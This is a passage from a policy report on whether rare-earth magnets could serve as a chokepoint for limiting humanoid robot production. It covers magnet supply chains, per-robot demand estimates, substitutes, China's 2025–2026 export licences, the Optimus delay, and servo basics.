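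The main ingredient of an NdFeB magnet is a crystal with two neodymium atoms and fourteen iron atoms for every boron atom. The iron supplies most of the magnetism, and the neodymium holds it in one direction. Rare earths make up about 30% of the magnet's weight, usually neodymium with some praseodymium, which is chemically similar. The magnet's field is about three times as strong as that of ferrite, the cheap ceramic in loudspeakers and fridge magnets.

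These magnets tolerate heat poorly. When a joint holds a heavy load, its motor warms up, and the current in the coils can produce a field that opposes the magnets' own. Above about 80°C, this field can reverse the magnetization in parts of a basic NdFeB magnet. Those parts stay reversed after the magnet cools, which permanently weakens the motor. Dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, make the magnetization harder to reverse. Magnets that contain them can withstand up to 230°C, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare Earth Elements*.

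Both metals slightly weaken the magnet, because their own magnetism points against that of the iron. They are also expensive. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts the average 2025 price at $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide. Magnet makers therefore add as little as they can, and some joints may need none. Musk mentioned only the arms when describing how China's 2025 export restrictions had affected Optimus. Adamas Intelligence suggests that perhaps only the arm magnets contained heavy rare earths, though it also says Musk may have misspoken.

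### From mine to magnet

Many mines dig up hard rock, crush it and concentrate the rare-earth minerals. Dysprosium and terbium come largely from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners wash the metals out with a chemical solution, sometimes by pumping it into the ground. Both methods produce a mixture of many rare earths.

Rare earths are difficult to separate because they are almost identical chemically. A plant stirs a watery solution of them with an organic liquid that absorbs some elements slightly better than others. It lets the two liquids settle apart, then repeats the process through a long chain of tanks until each element is pure enough. The process yields oxides, which a plant typically turns into metal by dissolving them in molten salt and passing an electric current through it.

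Manufacturers then melt the metal with iron and boron, cool the alloy quickly into thin flakes, and mill the flakes into powder. A press squeezes the powder into a block inside a strong magnetic field, which lines up the grains so that their magnetism adds up. A furnace then sinters the block, heating the grains until they fuse. Workers cut the block to shape, coat the pieces with nickel or resin because the alloy corrodes easily, and magnetise them with a powerful pulse.

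For motors that run hot, a factory can also spread dysprosium or terbium on the cut magnet and heat it again before adding the protective coating. In this technique, called grain boundary diffusion, the metal seeps along the boundaries between the grains, where magnetization usually starts to reverse, so a small amount protects the whole magnet. The IEA (2026) reports that patents cover much of the technique. Only one company outside China sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the price of Chinese equipment.

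China's dominance is much greater after the mine than at it:

| Stage | China's share, around 2024 | Main producers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all four magnet rare earths | 60% | United States, Australia, Myanmar |
| Mining, dysprosium and terbium | About 40% | Myanmar, with over 40% |
| Refining, all four | 91% | Malaysia, United States |
| Refining, dysprosium and terbium | Over 99% | Hardly any |
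| Sintered magnets | 94% | Japan, with about 5% |

The figure for refined dysprosium and terbium comes from Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026), and the other figures come from the IEA's report. Neither source gives a share for metal and alloy. China's share is probably about as high as its share for magnets, because it has little reason to import alloy for the magnets it makes.

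Some sources put China's share of rare-earth mining at about 69%. Mining Technology gives 69.2% of the 390,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2025. That total includes cerium and lanthanum, which are abundant, cheap and of little use in strong magnets.

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top supplier's share of refining at 85% in 2025, down from over 90% in 2023, because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. It projects that the share will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

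Geology explains little of China's dominance in magnet production. China has about half of the world's known rare-earth reserves, and in 2005 it made about half of the world's sintered magnets, with Japan making nearly all the rest. China's share grew with the help of state quotas, cheap energy, a huge home market and a local industry that makes the furnaces and presses. Other countries could rebuild the production they lost, though slowly.

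The chokepoint is China as a whole rather than any one company. Beijing can control the supply because it sets the mining and refining quotas and decides who may export. *SMM's 2025 NdFeB Market (2025)*, by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, puts the leading Chinese magnet makers' combined share of capacity at 73.5%, which leaves over a quarter to smaller firms. A foreign government therefore couldn't control the supply by winning over one firm, as the United States could with ASML.

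### How much magnet a robot needs

Adamas Intelligence estimated in 2025 that 2,000 Optimus robots would need less than 10 tonnes of NdFeB magnets, or less than 5 kg each, and "mere kilograms" of dysprosium or terbium in total. *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* (Argus, 2025) gives 2–4 kg of magnets per humanoid, and *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* (Adamas Intelligence) gives about 4 kg for an advanced model. These estimates may not be independent, since SMM and Argus both pair 2–4 kg with "more than 40" motors, which suggests a common source. A robot with 4 kg of magnets and 40 motors would have about 100 grams of magnet per motor.

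World magnet output is uncertain. SMM puts China's output at about 330,000 tonnes in 2025, but that figure is for blanks, the rough blocks that factories still have to cut. Scrap has traditionally equalled 25–30% of Chinese output, according to Argus' *China's recycled rare earth output falls in 2024*. Subtracting the scrap and adding about 6% for other countries gives about 250,000 tonnes of finished magnets. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* estimates that 10 billion robots would need 186 years of world magnet output, which implies 215,000 tonnes a year if each robot has 4 kg.

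The table assumes 4 kg per humanoid, world output of 250,000 tonnes, and 60,000 tonnes for electric cars, which is roughly Argus's forecast for 2025.

| Humanoids built in a year | Magnets needed | Share of world output | Compared with electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (IDC's count for 2025) | 72 tonnes | 0.03% | 0.1% as much |
| 1 million | 4,000 tonnes | 1.6% | 7% as much |
| 10 million | 40,000 tonnes | 16% | Two-thirds as much |
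| 100 million | 400,000 tonnes | 160% | Nearly seven times as much |

SMM's *The surge in humanoid robot sales* reports a similar estimate from the brokerage Tianfeng Securities of 200,000–400,000 tonnes for 100 million robots. The figure for electric cars may be too low, because SMM's *NdFeB Production May Increase Slightly in 2025* (2025) forecasts 75,000 tonnes for Chinese electric cars alone. A higher figure would make the humanoids' share even smaller.

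One humanoid needs about as much magnet material as one electric car, whose drive motor contains 2–4 kg according to the IEA. Electric cars use far more in total only because so many are sold, over 17 million in 2024. Even electric bikes and scooters use far more magnet material in total than humanoids do today. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026) reports that China made 54.1 million of them in 2025 with about 450 grams of magnet each, or 24,000 tonnes in all.

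Industrial arms also use more magnet material than humanoids. SMM assumes an average of 20 kg per industrial robot. For the roughly 600,000 installed worldwide in 2025, that would be 12,000 tonnes, about 5% of world output. This is probably too high, because small arms surely need much less than 20 kg. SMM must also be counting a broader group of machines than the International Federation of Robotics does, since it expects China alone to make 868,200 industrial robots in 2026, more than the whole world installed in 2025.

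### Why cutting total supply would miss the robots

If the producing countries agreed to make 20% fewer magnets, output would fall by 50,000 tonnes, nearly as much as all electric cars use. The world's humanoid makers would still need only 72 tonnes, and they could easily outbid other buyers. At Argus's Chinese price for early 2025, the neodymium and praseodymium in a robot's 4 kg of magnets cost about $90. A tenfold price rise would add around $800 to a robot that sells for nearly $30,000. Makers of cheap fans and scooters would stop buying long before robot makers did.

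Carmakers would also free up magnets by redesigning their motors. Each electric car built with a magnet-free motor would leave roughly enough magnets for one more humanoid robot, so limiting the total magnet supply could disrupt the car industry for years without keeping magnets from robots.

Magnet tonnage also can't be used to detect a robot programme, because robots need too little of it. SMM's estimate of Chinese output appears to be rounded to the nearest 10,000 tonnes, which is enough for 2.5 million humanoids. According to SMM, China exported about 67 tonnes of magnets to Iran in 2025. That was only 0.11% of its magnet exports, but nearly enough for every humanoid sold worldwide that year. A state could hide the magnets for 100,000 robots within the normal monthly variation in its car industry's magnet use.

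Humanoids would become a significant source of demand for rare-earth magnets at somewhere between 5 and 15 million robots a year. At 6 million, they would use about a tenth of today's magnet output, enough to show up in trade statistics and to compete seriously with other buyers. At 15 million, they would use as much as electric cars do now. If shipments doubled every year after reaching the 750,000 that IDC expects in 2030, they would pass 6 million in 2033 and 12 million in 2034. The threshold would be higher if magnet output grew in the meantime, and lower if each robot needed more magnet material. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* (2026) forecasts that the number of motors in an average humanoid will rise from 30–40 towards 78, although many of the extra ones would be small finger motors. It also forecasts that robots will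 be the largest use of these magnets by 2040.

Magnet supply may limit robot production too late for the safety purpose. Replacing 30 million people with one humanoid each would require 120,000 tonnes of magnets, or about six months of world output. Thirty million is in line with Cotra's guess of how many people AI systems now need. If the robots were built over five years, they would use a tenth of each year's magnet output, which other industries could give up without much trouble. Magnets would seriously constrain a robot workforce of that size only if someone tried to build it within a year or two.

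### Weaker magnets, or none

The easiest substitute is an NdFeB magnet without heavy rare earths, but it has a lower temperature limit. If the limit falls from 150°C to 100°C and the surroundings are at 30°C, the motor can warm by 70 degrees instead of 120, so it can give off only 58% as much heat. Since heat grows with the square of the torque, the torque it can sustain falls by about 24%. A humanoid may lose less, because a robot that works next to people can't let its joints get very hot anyway. SMM reports that Chinese factories adopted these magnets faster in 2025, and some makers elsewhere replaced dysprosium and terbium with holmium, another heavy rare earth, until China announced controls on that too.

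Factories can also replace some of the neodymium with cerium. Chinese output of cerium magnets reached 90,000–100,000 tonnes in 2024, according to Argus' *Viewpoint*. These magnets are cheaper but weaker, and they suit undemanding motors better than the motor in a humanoid's knee.

Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but their field is only a third as strong as that of rare-earth magnets. To produce the same torque, a motor with ferrite magnets must either draw about three times the current, which generates nine times the heat in its windings, or be about three times as large. Rotor designs that concentrate the field into a smaller area recover part of the loss.

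Iron nitride magnets could in theory match or beat neodymium magnets without using rare earths. In practice, iron nitride demagnetises easily and breaks down at sintering temperatures, so factories need another way to form it into solid blocks. The Japanese firms Proterial and Aichi Steel are also developing magnets free of rare earths, according to S&P Global (2026). None of these alternatives is yet an established source of magnets for compact robot joints.

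Some motors have no permanent magnets. A reluctance motor has a rotor of shaped steel, which turns to line up with the field from the coils around it. Induction motors and wound-rotor motors create the rotor's field with electric current. Adamas Intelligence notes that switching to induction or wound-rotor motors would raise demand for copper. All of these motors use energy to produce a field that a permanent magnet provides without using any. The IEA estimates that motors with rare-earth magnets use 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones, which is a big difference for a robot like Boston Dynamics' Atlas, whose battery lasts two to four hours.

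Using coils instead of permanent magnets becomes a greater disadvantage as motors shrink. A magnet with half the length, width and thickness produces a field of the same strength, but a coil half the size has only a quarter of the cross-section to carry its current. The gap that the field must cross is also half as wide, which halves the current needed. The current per square millimetre of wire still doubles, so each cubic millimetre of copper gives off four times as much heat. Car motors are large enough to cope with this heat, unlike the motors in robot fingers. Even for cars, IDTechEx expects rare-earth magnets to keep over 70% of the market for electric drive motors during the next decade, so the alternatives evidently have drawbacks for carmakers too.

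Avoiding rare-earth magnets also makes it harder to avoid precision gears, and vice versa. The wide motors that can replace strain-wave gears usually need more magnet material. A weak ferrite motor can still move a heavy joint slowly through a high-ratio gearbox, but in a compact joint that gearbox would probably be a strain-wave gear. Limiting the supply of both parts would therefore restrict robot production more than limiting either one alone.

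Magnets lose no performance when recycled well. The IEA expects recycling to reduce the need for newly mined magnet material by up to 35% by 2050. Most recyclable material today is factory scrap in China, but old cars and wind turbines will provide more elsewhere. Europe will produce about a quarter of the world's magnet scrap from electric cars by 2030. Recycling already matters for a small robot programme, because the motors of around 13,000 scrapped electric cars contain some 40 tonnes of magnets, enough material for 10,000 humanoids before processing losses.

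### Scores on the five tests

| Test | NdFeB magnets | Dysprosium and terbium |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect production? | Medium | Medium |
| Can suppliers exclude buyers? | Medium | Low |
| Can regulators count them usefully? | Low | Low |
| Do few firms supply them? | Medium by firm, high by country | High |
| Do robots take most of the supply? | Low | Low |

Separation plants are large and produce a lot of chemical waste, so outsiders can find them, but finding a plant does not reveal which magnets will end up in robots. Refining is more concentrated for dysprosium and terbium than for any other robot material considered so far, but both would be very hard to keep from a determined buyer. The amount in 2,000 Optimus robots would fit in a suitcase, and a maker that could not get any could accept somewhat weaker or cooler-running joints.

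Counting robots would work better if records followed each magnet into a product. From 2028, the European Union will require a label and a digital record for magnets above 0.2 kg, under a law that names industrial robots, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. A humanoid's magnets exceed that weight in total, but those in a single joint usually do not, so the rule's value for counting robots depends on whether regulators apply the threshold to the whole robot or to each joint. China already has a more complete system. Since 2025 it has required companies to log all movements of rare-earth products in a state database, which could help Beijing check that its own robot makers comply with a limit. To check this themselves, rival governments would need access to the database and a way to compare it with what factories ship.

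Restricting rare-earth magnets can do little to limit robot production worldwide without China's cooperation. Chinese firms made at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and no other country can cut off their magnet supply. China can withhold magnets from firms elsewhere, but that would directly affect only the remaining 5% or less of shipments.

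## China's rare-earth export licences, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, China began requiring a government licence for each export of seven rare earths and of the magnets that contain some of them. The next month, its magnet shipments to the United States fell to roughly a tenth of their usual level. Factories abroad stopped because they ran out of magnets, and the shortage probably delayed Tesla's Optimus robot somewhat. The Chinese companies that build nearly all of the world's humanoids needed no licences, because these applied only to exports. The controls are the closest anyone has come to testing whether restricting a part can limit robot production, although Beijing was bargaining over trade and technology and showed no interest in limiting robots.

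### How a licence works

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) on 4 April 2025, and it took effect the same day. It covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium as metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets, and NdFeB magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. NdFeB magnets with neither metal need no licence. The announcement gives no minimum content, so a magnet with even a little dysprosium seems to need a licence.

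The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but the foreign buyer supplies much of the paperwork. *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*, a customer guide from the seller Advanced Magnets, describes the steps. The buyer sends the exporter an original certificate naming the end user and end use, and a description of the companies involved. The exporter submits everything to its provincial commerce department, which checks that the file is complete and passes it to the national commerce ministry, MOFCOM, within two working days. MOFCOM decides after a main review that usually takes up to 45 working days (nine weeks), and the licence follows within a day of approval. According to the law firm Clark Hill's advice to companies, *China Expands Export Controls on Rare Earths, Magnets, and High-Tech Materials*, both parties must sign the declarations and disclose every stop on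 the way to the final user.

Industry insiders in SMM's *Export licenses for at least six rare earth magnetic material enterprises* put the review at 45–60 working days and said that each magnet formula needed its own application. According to Adamas Intelligence's *China REE Export Restrictions* (2025), every order also needs a licence, and suppliers advised applying three to four months before delivery. These rules are hardest on a company that is still changing its design, because changing the magnet formula in a motor means applying again. Zhou (2026), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists incomplete or inconsistent paperwork among the most frequent causes of delay.

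MOFCOM has since made the procedure easier for some buyers. Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of general rare earth export licenses* describes a standing licence that lets an exporter keep supplying one customer. The ministry has also offered a "green channel" for exports to the European Union, though Zhou wrote in April 2026 that its effect on waiting times was not yet clear.

Since June 2025, the European Commission has kept its own records of the licensing process through an online tool where companies register their licence requests and any trouble at customs (European Commission, *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions*, 2025). Records from both buyers and sellers would be useful if rival states ever had to check each other's counts of robot parts.

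The end-use promise is hard to enforce because MOFCOM has little power over magnets once they leave China. Its main sanction is to refuse the buyer's next licence, which is a much greater threat to a carmaker that needs magnets every month than to a buyer that needs a single batch.

MOFCOM's guidance on the export controls also exempts electronic components and electronic products made from the magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If a joint motor counts as one of these, a foreign robot maker could avoid the licence by importing whole motors instead of loose magnets. It could then build as many robots as before, with more of the work done in China.

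### Four measures that are easy to confuse

| Date | Measure | What it restricts | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Announcement 18 | Seven rare earths and some magnets, to every country | In force (December 2026) |
| 9 October 2025 | Announcements 55–58, 61 and 62 | Five more rare earths, production equipment, technology, and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
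| 6 January 2026 | Announcement 1 of 2026 | Any dual-use item for military users or purposes in Japan | In force (September 2026) |
| 22 June 2026 | Announcement 23 of 2026 | Any dual-use item for ten US entities | In force (June 2026) |

China's April 2025 licensing requirement for rare-earth exports has stayed in force, while Beijing suspended the October package, which got more attention. People often mix up these first two measures, according to Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the controls. Japan's trade promotion agency judged from companies' enquiries in 2025 that the April measure had affected them most.

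The April licences control rare-earth products, and the October package would also have controlled the means of making them elsewhere, including sintering furnaces and the centrifuges that separate rare earths. *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Chinese citizens would have needed permission to work on rare-earth mines, refineries or magnet plants abroad. A country that wanted to keep its chokepoint for long would restrict both equipment and workers, because a foreign magnet industry needs the machines and people who know how to run them.

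Announcement 61, the most ambitious part of the package, applied to sales between two foreign countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation, describes three kinds of item that a company outside China would need MOFCOM's permission to export. The first is a foreign-made item, such as a magnet, in which certain Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of the value. The second is an item that a foreign factory made from Chinese rare earths using Chinese refining, magnet-making or recycling technology. The third is a listed item that originally came from China, so a German dealer would have needed MOFCOM's approval to resell Chinese magnets to an American customer. MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to all military users, companies on its control lists and those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

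The 0.1% threshold is a share of value, not weight, and it is very low for a magnet. If a Japanese factory sells a kilogram of magnets for $60, the threshold is six cents, which bought about a quarter of a gram of dysprosium oxide at the average 2025 price. Almost any heat-resistant magnet containing Chinese dysprosium would have needed a licence. A whole robot probably would not have needed one, even if the rule covered complete machines, because the threshold for a $30,000 humanoid is $30 and the few grams of dysprosium or terbium in an Optimus cost a few dollars at most. Anyone trying to regulate robots with such a rule would have to apply it to parts.

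CSIS compares Announcement 61 to the American foreign direct product rule, which Washington has used to stop companies in other countries from selling chips to China if they rely on American technology. China therefore copied the main legal tool of chip controls and applied it to magnets, but MOFCOM suspended the whole package for every country on 7 November 2025, before anyone learned how well it would work. China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) gives 8 November as the date the controls would have taken effect, and describes the suspension as an exchange for a one-year pause in an American rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms.

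The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. A day earlier, the ministry extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and gave no details, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences remain in force.

The January 2026 measure restricts exports of dual-use items to Japan based on who will use them and whether the use would add to Japan's military strength, rather than on a list of goods. The ministry also holds companies in third countries responsible if they pass Chinese goods on to such users. In February it put 40 Japanese companies and institutions on its control lists. Japan is the only sizeable producer of sintered magnets besides China, so restricting supplies to Japan also weakens the main alternative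 to Chinese magnets.

The June 2026 measure bans dual-use exports to ten American entities unless MOFCOM gives special permission. SMM's *China Hits Back* classes eight of them as defence-oriented, including Jaia Robotics and the motor maker Aveox. The other two are MP Materials, which runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory. Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added 80 Chinese parent companies to its list of firms with military links. SMM, which is based in Shanghai and takes Beijing's side in the dispute, expects almost no effect on China's total magnet exports, because other American customers can still buy them.

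Most recently, on 24 November 2026, China extended a separate suspension of its controls on sales to the United States of three other minerals, gallium, germanium and antimony. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) is inconsistent about how long the extension lasts, and describes any rare-earth relief for Japan as uncertain.

### Magnet exports before, during and after

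China shipped 46.4 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Before the controls, a typical month was probably around 500 tonnes, because the United States takes about 10% of China's magnet exports, according to SMM, and those exports averaged about 5,000 tonnes a month in 2024. The 2024 average follows from Tom's Hardware's report that China exported 45,290 tonnes worldwide in 2025 up to the autumn, 5.2% less than a year earlier.

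| Month | Magnets shipped to the United States | Compared with a typical month in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 46 tonnes | 9% |
| August 2025 | About 590 tonnes | 118% |
| July 2026 | About 640 tonnes | 128% |
| August 2026 | 512 tonnes | 102% |

MOFCOM's review takes about nine weeks, so an exporter who applied on the first day of the controls could expect an answer in June. Trade would have almost stopped in May even if the ministry had meant to approve every application, and the May collapse therefore does not show that it was refusing them. A government that introduces a licence without first preparing buyers and officials will cause a stoppage of about this length, whether or not it intends one.

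Decisions in Beijing caused some of the damage. CSIS recounts that Chinese and American negotiators agreed in Switzerland on 11 May 2025 to a truce that included restoring access to rare earths. China then delayed the export licences, and American manufacturers began shutting down production. The two governments reached a new agreement in London on 11 June. Trapnell (2026), in *As Trump meets Xi, China still holds the upper hand*, names Ford among the affected companies.

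By August 2025, shipments to the United States were above their usual level, probably because buyers were restocking. China's worldwide magnet exports fell only slightly over most of that year, so the licences mainly caused a short, severe shortage. Exports then reached a record in the first half of 2026. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that most countries could buy freely while China held back supplies to the United States and Japan.

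Japan's figures suggest China can restrict one country while selling more to others. Magnet shipments to Japan were 52.2% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. They were 17.1% lower in August, at about 212 tonnes, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan fell by 48% in August.

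Other monthly changes are harder to interpret. Shipments to the United States were 13% lower in August 2026 than a year earlier, and the research firm Capital Economics accused China of testing the truce by slowing its approvals. But shipments to Germany, which none of the four measures targets, fell by 22% in the same month. The American total was also still close to its pre-control level, if the estimate of 500 tonnes is about right.

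Total rare-earth trade shows a similar split between countries. According to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), shipments of rare earths and related products to the United States were 49% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, and those to Japan were 43.8% lower. Shipments to the Netherlands more than doubled, to 1,400 tonnes. Rotterdam is a port for much of Europe, so the increase might be ordinary European demand, but it might also include goods bound for buyers whom China was restricting. Customs totals don't separate the two.

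China may also be exporting less raw material while it sells more finished magnets. Its exports of rare-earth metals fell by 8.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). The magnet figures cover only the first half of the year, so the two aren't fully comparable. If the pattern is real, it would help China keep its share of magnet production, because foreign magnet factories need the raw material.

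Buyers were still reporting shortages long after the 2025 stoppages. In July 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, warned the Senate that too few critical minerals were arriving from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). A September summit in Washington made no progress on the shortage, which was affecting both military and commercial supply chains, according to Fulco in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. These complaints can be true even if magnet tonnage is back to normal, because "critical minerals" include much more than magnets, and a shortage of one heat-resistant grade can stop a production line while ordinary magnets are plentiful.

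MiningMX describes magnet prices as still elevated in September 2026, but price matters little to robot makers, and far less than a missing export licence. In July 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. At that price, the two metals in a humanoid's magnets would cost about $40 more than at the Chinese price in early 2025.

### A bargaining tool

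The controls changed whenever relations between governments did, and none of the steps described here followed a change in robot production. Beijing introduced the April licences in response to American tariffs, which reached 145% on most Chinese goods. It announced the October package shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and suspended it after they reached a deal. The measure against Japan followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, and the list of ten American entities followed the Pentagon's list. The two-month extension came shortly before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

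Announcement 18 cites national security and non-proliferation as the reasons for its controls. A MOFCOM spokesperson described the October controls as limited in scope and promised easier licensing, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). Security is probably part of the motive, since MOFCOM singles out military users in several of the measures. But China suspended the strictest controls for everyone in return for a trade concession, which it would have had little reason to do if weapons were its only concern.

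Using rare-earth magnets for bargaining makes them less useful for limiting robot production. A country that has promised its rivals a steady supply in return for lower tariffs cannot easily withhold magnets from their robot makers without breaking the deal. If it refused a licence on safety grounds, the buyer's government would assume it was applying economic pressure. A limit on robots would also have to last for years, but companies plan around these controls only a few months at a time.

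Beijing has good reason to keep magnets for bargaining. The United States will depend on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s, according to the Reuters article *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026). If China committed its magnets to a robot agreement, it would give up some of its strongest leverage in every other negotiation.

### How much the licences delayed Optimus

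Tesla is the best-known robot maker to have blamed the licences for a delay. On 22 April 2025, less than three weeks after the controls began, Elon Musk told investors that a "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus. Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that exporters expected weeks of delay. McKenna's *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* (2025) cited a Shanghai export-control lawyer who thought shipments to the United States would wait at least six months for a licence.

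Musk said China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use, and added that they were only going into a humanoid robot. That assurance is weaker for a humanoid than for a car motor, because the same robot can carry boxes or ammunition, and new software could change its use long after the buyer has signed the certificate. Licensing by declared use therefore works best for products whose use is fixed when they leave the factory.

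Musk also said, wrongly, that any rare-earth magnet needed a licence. The controls leave out NdFeB magnets without dysprosium or terbium. Tesla could have bought those without a licence and accepted arms that were somewhat weaker or needed more time to cool, although redesigning and testing the motors might have taken as long as waiting for the licence.

Tesla needed export permission for a few particular magnets for its humanoids. Its car production didn't help because, as Musk told investors, its cars mostly don't use those magnets. The overall supply of magnets was sufficient. Even the 46.4 tonnes that reached the United States in May 2025 would have been enough for 11,600 humanoids with 4 kg of magnets each, and Tesla was hoping to build "thousands" by the end of the year.

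Nobody has published how many robots Tesla lost to the controls, but a rough upper limit is 3,750. This assumes that Tesla planned to build 5,000 robots at a steady pace over the last eight months of 2025 and lost six of those months waiting for a licence. It also assumes that everything else was ready, which it clearly was not.

Eighteen months later, Tesla was still in early production. On its October 2026 earnings call, Musk said that the robot's AI, electromechanical design and durability all still needed work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla wanted to make sure that the robot would not wear out after a month of use. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that were still not reliable enough. Lambert does not list magnets among the obstacles. Musk now expects the first deliveries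 to outside customers around the end of 2027.

The licences therefore probably delayed Tesla's prototype building by between a few weeks and half a year, while design problems explain most of the delay since then. The licences may not have lengthened the total delay, because engineers could keep working on the hands and the software while they waited for arm magnets. Musk also had a reason to stress the magnets in April 2025, since a trade dispute is easier to explain to investors than a robot that doesn't work well yet.

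The same licences could harm Tesla far more once the design works. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company's factory in Fremont, California, has most of a production line for a million robots a year, though reaching that rate could take a year or longer. A million robots with 4 kg of magnets each would need about 330 tonnes of magnets a month, nearly two-thirds of all the magnets China shipped to the United States in August 2026. A company making prototypes can rely on a small stockpile, but a factory of that size could not easily hide its needs or replace its supplier.

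### Robots built in China

Export licences apply only to goods leaving China, so MOFCOM's decisions never restricted Chinese robot makers, which buy their magnets at home. Humanoid production, nearly all of it Chinese, grew quickly while the controls were in force, and IDC counted more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026) cites projections of more than 100,000 Chinese humanoids in a single year, but the article promotes an American rare-earth company that profits from alarm about China.

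The licences may even have helped these companies slightly. A foreign competitor has to describe its product to MOFCOM and wait two or three months for some of its magnets, while a Chinese maker can order more the same day. The exemption for finished electronic products also gives foreign companies a reason to buy complete Chinese motors. Both effects would move robot production towards China without reducing the world total much.

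To take part in coordinated limits on robot production, Beijing would need to license magnet sales to robot makers inside China. It could build on the forms that name each end user and the database where companies already record domestic movements of rare-earth products. Officials would still have to identify the few kilograms of magnets that go into each robot at companies that also make cars, which none of the 2025 and 2026 controls required them to do.

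## Motors, position sensors and force sensors

Motors are the clearest example of a robot part that nobody could withhold for long. Firms in Asia, Europe and America make them, and cars, lifts, machine tools and appliances use far more of them than robots do. Much the same is true of encoders, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These parts are the best evidence for the view that robot production is too diffuse to control. The force sensors in robots' wrists and ankles do look scarce, but their price is falling even though demand is growing fast.

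### How a servo works

A servo is a motor in a loop that keeps correcting its position, often a thousand or more times a second. Suppose an elbow should be at 90 degrees and the encoder reports 89. The controller works out how much torque to command, for example with this rule:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × speed

If the stiffness is 5 newton-metres per degree and the joint is at rest one degree from its target, the controller calls for a torque of 5 newton-metres. The drive, a circuit that switches the motor's current on and off very quickly, then sets the current needed to produce that torque. If the motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per amp and the reducer multiplies that by 100, half an amp is enough. The motor turns, the encoder measures the new angle, and the controller recalculates the torque. The damping term lowers the torque as the joint speeds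 up, so that the arm doesn't swing past its target.

Under this rule, a joint at rest produces torque only when it is away from its target position. An elbow holding 10 kg half a metre from the joint needs about 49 newton-metres of torque, so it would settle almost ten degrees too low. Controllers therefore add torque for weights they can predict, or keep increasing the torque until the error is gone. According to McKinsey, a humanoid's computer must coordinate 20 to 40 main joints in this way.

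The encoder limits how accurate the loop can be. An encoder that divides a turn into 131,072 steps can place the end of a 60 cm forearm to within about 0.03 mm. A much coarser encoder would be enough on the motor's side of a 100-to-1 gearbox, because the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. But its readings miss any bending in the gear. Renishaw's *Robotics*, a page from the British encoder maker, quotes the Spanish humanoid maker PAL Robotics, whose engineers measure both the motor and the joint because flex in the gears makes it harder to keep a robot balanced.

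### What makes a motor good enough for a robot

A robot's joint motor has to hold still under load, reverse quickly and push smoothly at very low speed, all without weighing much. Ordinary motors are bad at this partly because their magnets pull on the iron teeth that hold the coils, which makes the rotor move in small jerks. Makers of robot motors reduce this effect, called cogging, by setting the teeth or magnets at a slight angle. They also keep the rotor light so it can change speed quickly, and pack in as much copper as they can to limit heat.

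Large joints often use frameless motors, which come as a bare ring of coils and a ring of magnets. The robot maker builds these into the joint, which saves the weight of a housing and leaves a hole in the middle for cables. Fingers often use coreless motors. Their coils have no iron inside, so they turn smoothly, without cogging, and can start and stop very quickly.

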